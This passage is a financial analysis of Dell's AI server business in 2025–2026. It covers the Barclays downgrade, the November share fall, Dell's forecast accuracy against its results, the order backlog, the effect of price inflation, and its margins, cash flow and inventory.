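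### The Barclays downgrade

On October 14, 2026, Barclays lowered its rating on Dell's shares from "overweight" to "equal weight", meaning it no longer expected them to outperform similar shares. They fell 11% that day. Barclays analyst Tim Long saw no "meaningful AI inflection yet" among ordinary companies. *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Barclays estimated businesses were spending just 5% of their IT budgets on AI and attributed Dell's strong enterprise sales more to memory prices than to AI. At about the same time, the research firm Gartner warned that demand from companies and consumers was too low to support the spending on AI infrastructure.

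Long had raised the issue with Dell's executives a year earlier, at the October 2025 meeting. He asked for "proof points" that enterprises would pay for AI servers with new money, since in his experience a company spends a fixed amount on servers and only changes the mix. Clarke answered that AI succeeds when companies treat it as a business imperative, and that proof of a return would bring in extra dollars. He gave no figures, and he said that IT budgets were shifting to AI, which sounds more like Long's view than his own. Michael Dell talked about saving on electricity by replacing old servers in Europe.

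Barclays' 5% figure will miss some AI spending if, as Michael Dell argues, that spending is moving outside IT budgets. He has not said how much of it is moving.

The downgrade was also milder than the market's reaction to it. *Dell Falls 8% as Barclays Cuts Rating and Target to $574* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Long still expected Dell to beat earnings estimates, though by smaller amounts. The new $574 target was close to the share price before the fall, and Long argued that the shares already reflected the good news.

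His criticism was about enterprises, while most of Dell's AI orders come from neoclouds and other very large buyers. But if ordinary companies adopt AI slowly, AI developers will earn less from them and have less to spend on renting machines from neoclouds. Investors seem to have made this connection, as CoreWeave's shares fell 15% that week, more than Dell's did on the day of the downgrade.

### The fall in Dell's shares in November 2026

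The November sell-off was much larger. By the afternoon of November 20, Dell's shares were at $281, down 10% that day and 34% for the month, according to *Dell Stock Plunges 10% in the AI Selloff* (Phillips, 2026). They were 52% below their record close of September 17, which came eight days after Michael Dell told the Goldman Sachs conference that he saw no double ordering, but were still up 123% for the year.

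A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years and how much risk they are willing to take, so it can halve even if no customer cancels an order. Dell had published no news that day, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Super Micro Computer and Nvidia fell with it, so investors were probably turning against AI hardware stocks in general. Four days later Dell reported record earnings per share and $60.2 billion of new AI orders.

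The price after those results, $299, was about 10 times the adjusted earnings of $29.68 a share that Dell forecast for FY27. XTB's ratio in July was at least three times as high, and its different forecast period cannot explain most of the difference. Investors were paying far less for each dollar of current profit, which suggests that they doubted the profit would last. Record orders do not settle that doubt, because it is about what happens after Dell has filled them.

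Falling share prices can also reduce demand. A neocloud whose shares drop by 15% has to sell about 18% more shares to raise the same amount, and its lenders may ask for higher interest. If it then buys fewer servers, investors' fear of a slowdown has helped cause one. Dell's November results could not show whether this had begun, because they covered orders taken up to October 30, before the worst of the sell-off.

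## How did the forecasts compare with Dell's AI server revenue?

Dell has sold far more AI servers than it forecast. It first expected to ship $15 billion of them in FY26 and sold about $25 billion. It first forecast $50 billion for FY27 and had raised that to $78 billion by November 2026. Michael Dell repeated the $50 billion figure in April 2026, according to MarketBeat's summary of his call with Bank of America. The other forecasts came from the company's finance chiefs or its results announcements.

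The table gives all amounts in billions of dollars. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from others.

| Fiscal year | Date of forecast | Who made it | AI server forecast | Result | Orders | Closing backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY24 | – | – | – | – | – | 3* |
| FY25 | – | – | – | 10 (shipments) | 11 | 4* |
| FY26 | Feb 2025 | Company | 15 (shipments) | 24.7* | 64 | 43* |
| | Aug 2025 | McGill | 20 (shipments) | | | |
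| | Nov 2025 | Kennedy | 25 (shipments) | | | |
| FY27 | Feb 2026 | Company | 50 | 55* in nine months | 145* in nine months | 132.3 after nine months |
| | May 2026 | Company | 60 | | | |
| | Sept 2026 | Kennedy | 74 | | | |
| | Nov 2026 | Company | 78 | | | |

Dell forecast AI server shipments for FY26 and AI server revenue for FY27. The two measures are close. Revenue of $22.0 billion in the quarter to October 2026 was up 291% from a year earlier, which implies $5.6 billion in the earlier quarter, the same as the shipments Dell reported for that quarter.

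CBINEWS's *戴尔科技集团公布 2027 财年第三财季财报* (2026) reproduced Dell's latest guidance table, which lists $78.0 billion as an increase of 216%. FY26 revenue was therefore 78.0 ÷ 3.16, or $24.7 billion. CRN's *Dell AI Server Momentum Accelerates With Record $60.9B In Q2 AI Orders* reported in September that Dell was raising its forecast from $60 billion, the figure from its May revision.

The early backlog figures are calculated from later ones. In the first half of FY26, Dell took $17.7 billion of orders, shipped $10 billion and ended with a backlog of $11.7 billion, so it must have begun the year with about $4 billion.

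### One quarter ahead, and two

Dell forecast the next quarter much more accurately than the one after it. In August 2025 McGill expected about $10 billion of shipments in the second half of FY26, with slightly more in the third quarter than in the fourth. Third-quarter shipments were $5.6 billion, much as she had expected. Her forecast therefore implied about $4.4 billion for the fourth quarter, but Dell sold about twice that.

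Simon Leopold of Raymond James asked in November 2025 what had changed. According to Dell Technologies, Clarke cited new orders, the supply of parts and customers' readiness to take delivery. New orders are evidence of demand, but a building finished early can bring revenue forward without any increase in demand.

In September 2026 Kennedy forecast $19 billion for the quarter to October, and Dell sold $22.0 billion. That extra $3 billion accounts for most of the $4 billion Dell added to its full-year forecast in November, so Dell raised its expectation for the final quarter by only about $1 billion.

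Some of the AI forecasts were probably low on purpose. In August 2025 Clarke recalled describing the $15 billion forecast as "a plus" and said the new goal was "to run through the $20 billion", according to Dell Technologies. Executives have reason to be cautious because investors tend to punish a company that misses its guidance.

But Dell's forecasts are not always too low. On the September 2026 call, it expected PC division revenue to grow by roughly 15% in the next quarter. Revenue grew by 3%, about $1.5 billion short of the forecast, in the same quarter that AI server revenue beat its forecast. In August 2025, Dell had also cut its storage forecast for the year to no growth. General caution therefore doesn't fully explain why AI server revenue beat its forecasts, and Dell evidently did not foresee how fast AI orders would grow.

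Michael Dell said eight days after the September call that his company had the best information about demand in the industry, yet its PC forecast for just one quarter ahead was much too high. Limited supply may explain part of the shortfall, because Clarke had moved memory from PCs to servers earlier in the year.

The FY27 forecasts for AI servers depend at least as much on the supply of parts as on demand. Dell took $121.1 billion of orders in two quarters, far more than it expects to deliver in the whole year. When Dell raised its total revenue guidance by $25 billion in September, Clarke called the increase "a direct reflection of our ability to optimize what's coming in", according to Dell Technologies. So orders are better evidence of demand than the rise in AI server guidance from $60 billion to $78 billion.

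AI orders in the quarter to October were $60.2 billion, nearly five times the figure a year earlier but slightly below the previous quarter's $60.9 billion. Clarke said in the November release that demand "continues to accelerate". AI orders did not accelerate between those two quarters, though two quarters are too few to show that they have levelled off.

### A backlog worth six quarters

The latest backlog agrees closely with the figures that should produce it. In billions of dollars, opening backlog plus orders minus revenue gives

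95.0 + 60.2 − 22.0 = 133.2

Dell Technologies reported $132.3 billion, which is $0.9 billion less. Rounding could explain most of the gap, because Dell gave the opening figure only to the nearest billion. Cancelled or altered orders may explain the rest. Even if cancellations caused the whole gap, they would amount to less than 1% of the opening backlog, which supports Clarke's description of it as "very firm". (The check would miss any cancellations that Dell had already subtracted from its orders figure.)

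At $22.0 billion a quarter, Dell would need six quarters to deliver the backlog, or until about the end of April 2028. Michael Dell's forecast of no overbuilding "in the next couple of years" extends to roughly the same date. Dell's guidance for the rest of FY27 covers only about $23 billion of the backlog. Delivery of the remaining $109 billion or so depends on what happens after January 2027.

Part shortages are the most immediate reason for delay. In November Clarke said the gap between component supply and demand was still widening, Burke reported. In September he had listed shortages of DRAM, flash memory, processors, disk drives, optical parts and materials used in chip packaging. Makers of cooling equipment and power racks were also working at full capacity. A rack can't ship until Dell has all of its parts, so more memory alone would not clear the backlog.

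A customer may also want a different chip by the time Dell fills its order. In November 2025 Clarke said the backlog had shifted significantly toward Nvidia's GB300 chips. By September 2026 Dell had begun shipping racks with their successor, Vera Rubin. A company waiting until 2028 may ask for an even newer chip, which could change the price and the delivery date. It may also lose its funding or find that its building has no power.

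The backlog is growing partly because customers order earlier. Clarke said in September that large customers were placing orders "further in advance to ensure they have access to that supply", and he thought this was probably new. If a customer that needs 1,000 servers a quarter starts ordering four quarters ahead instead of two, its orders in the backlog double from 2,000 servers to 4,000, although it still uses 1,000 a quarter.

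### The forecast for fiscal 2030

Dell's longer forecast missed by much more. At the October 2025 analyst meeting, Kennedy set a target of 7% to 9% revenue growth a year through FY30. He said the starting point was the company's August guidance for FY26, which was $105 billion to $109 billion. From the midpoint, four years of growth gives, in billions of dollars,

107 × 1.07⁴ ≈ 140

107 × 1.09⁴ ≈ 151

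Dell's guidance for FY27 is already $202 billion.

Kennedy told Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho that the target implied AI server growth of 20% to 25% a year, according to Dell Technologies. Growth at that rate from the $20 billion then forecast for FY26 would bring sales to between $41 billion and $49 billion in FY30. Dell sold more than that in the first nine months of FY27.

Some analysts suspected at the time that the targets were low. Rakesh asked whether Dell was being conservative, and Amit Daryanani of Evercore hoped it would do better than 7% to 9%. Kennedy said that if the market turned out to be bigger, "we're there to play".

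Michael Dell's own target for earnings per share was also too low. He set a minimum of 15% growth a year, which would double earnings per share in five years, from the $9.55 that the company then forecast for FY26 to about $19. The company now expects $29.68 in FY27. Exceeding a minimum does not make him wrong, but his target was far below the current forecast despite his enthusiasm about the size of the AI market.

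The FY30 revenue forecast could still prove accurate. If revenue fell 25% from its expected FY27 level, it would be about $151 billion. That would be a severe slump, but Cisco's revenue fell by a larger percentage in a single quarter of 2001.

### What the market forecasts got wrong

At the same meeting Clarke compared forecasts that Dell had shown analysts in 2023 with newer ones. The old forecast for AI capital spending in 2025 was $200 billion, and he now expected more than $400 billion. For AI hardware and services in 2027, the forecast had risen from $124 billion to more than $310 billion. Expected electricity use by US data centers in 2028 had gone from 245 to 450. (The transcript garbles the units, but terawatt-hours would make sense.)

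The largest change was in the forecast for tokens from inference, the running of models after training. In 2023, Dell expected 1 quadrillion tokens in 2028. "Now it's 57 quadrillion, and I'm sure we're wrong," Clarke said.

The comparison for 2025 spending is the only one between a forecast and something close to a result, because that year was three-quarters over. The others compare an old forecast with a new one, which could be too high.

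Clarke's figures also weaken Michael Dell's argument that token growth is a sign customers will keep buying. The company's token forecast rose 57-fold, while its spending forecasts rose only 2- to 2.5-fold.

In September 2026 Clarke expected inference tokens to grow 87-fold, to 3,600 quadrillion, by 2030. In his May keynote, Michael Dell had forecast 35-fold growth by the same year. The two forecasts may have used different starting points, but a 2030 forecast that changes this much is weak support for building data centers now.

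Dell's forecasts for AI servers and the AI market were mostly too low, which is evidence against the suspicion that the company inflates its numbers to encourage customers to buy. But these errors all come from one upswing, so they are poor evidence that Dell would see a downturn coming. A company that underestimated AI server sales by half two quarters ahead could overestimate them by as much when orders start to fall.

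### How much of the growth is price?

Dell has not said how much of its growth comes from higher prices. On the September 2026 call, Daryanani and JPMorgan's Joseph Cardoso asked about this for traditional servers and storage. Clarke acknowledged "a notion of inflation inside our growth" and said servers cost more than in each of the previous few quarters.

Revenue is an especially poor guide to the number of traditional servers. Clarke said one of Dell's current machines can replace six to eight old ones, and one of the next generation can replace 12 to 14. Each new machine costs more because it has more processor cores and memory, so customers can end up with fewer machines while Dell's revenue rises. Revenue from traditional servers and networking rose 235% to $15.0 billion in the quarter to October, through some mixture of higher prices, better-equipped machines and more machines sold.

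For AI servers, a rough calculation can limit how much memory prices explain. Suppose that memory bought by Dell made up 10% of an AI server's price a year ago, that its cost has risen sixfold and that Dell passed on the whole increase. The same server would now cost

0.9 + (6 × 0.1) = 1.5 times as much

AI server revenue was 3.9 times its level of a year earlier, so Dell would have sold about 2.6 times as many servers, assuming memory made up 10% of the original price. For memory prices to explain all the growth, that share would have had to be 58%, which is implausible for a machine built around expensive GPUs. Newer GPUs may also cost more, so the increase in machines could be smaller than 2.6-fold, although each new machine can do more work.

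Memory prices probably had more effect on the rest of Dell's guidance. In September and November 2026 the company raised its total revenue forecast for FY27 by $35 billion. AI servers accounted for $18 billion of that, and the other $17 billion came from businesses such as traditional servers, where Clarke had acknowledged inflation. Barclays took a similar view.

### Profit, cash and inventory

Dell's gross margin was 18.1% in the quarter to May 2026, 26% lower than when it first reported AI server revenue in February 2025, according to Osmonbekov. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, said that lower gross margins indicate "worse unit economics" and that, unless they are temporary, investors have to allow for them when valuing the company. A Dell spokesperson replied that the AI business had grown on top of a strong core business and that Dell aimed to keep margins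 stable within each line of business.

In November Kennedy said greater efficiency was "driving higher profitability, even as AI servers become a larger part of our business", and the results support him. Operating income rose from $2.1 billion to $7.4 billion in a year, while revenue roughly doubled. Operating expenses fell from 11.8% of revenue to 7% because Dell spread them over far more sales.

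Most of that profit probably came from products other than AI servers. In October 2025, Kennedy called mid-single-digit operating margins on AI servers "non-negotiable". At a 5% margin, the latest quarter's $22.0 billion of AI server revenue would earn $1.1 billion. That would be about 15% of the infrastructure division's $7.1 billion operating income, although AI servers brought in just over half of its revenue. Traditional servers and storage would have earned the rest, helped by high prices during the shortage.

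Record AI shipments don't guarantee high AI profits either. In the quarter to August 1, 2025, Dell shipped $8.2 billion of AI servers, but it paid extra to get parts faster and reorganize its supply chain, and it was delivering early orders that Clarke later described as "aggressive" deals. The infrastructure division's operating margin fell to 8.8%, then recovered to 12.4% the next quarter, when AI shipments were smaller.

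Growth also ties up cash. In the quarter to July 2026 Dell reported $2.2 billion of cash flow from operations but $8.1 billion of "adjusted free cash flow". The adjusted figure is higher mainly because it excludes cash tied up in financing customers. Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America noted that customers owed materially more under this financing than before. Kennedy replied that the amounts had grown with the business, particularly AI, and that Dell remained selective and made mostly short-term loans.

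Inventories have risen faster than total revenue. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dell Technologies Q3 2027* (2026) reported that they reached $29.4 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $10.4 billion a year earlier. In November 2025 Kennedy called inventory a "litmus test" of whether Dell was changing how it bought parts. Inventory fell by about $300 million that quarter despite record orders, but by his test Dell has since changed how it buys parts.

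This is consistent with Michael Dell's statement in April that the company commits to supply only after it has orders. Dell needs many more parts to fill a backlog that has grown sevenfold in a year, and each memory chip costs more. But Dell bears the risk that customers will cancel, and that prices will fall on any parts whose buyers have not agreed to a fixed price. If its whole inventory lost a tenth of its value, Dell would lose $2.9 billion, or about 40% of the quarter's operating income.
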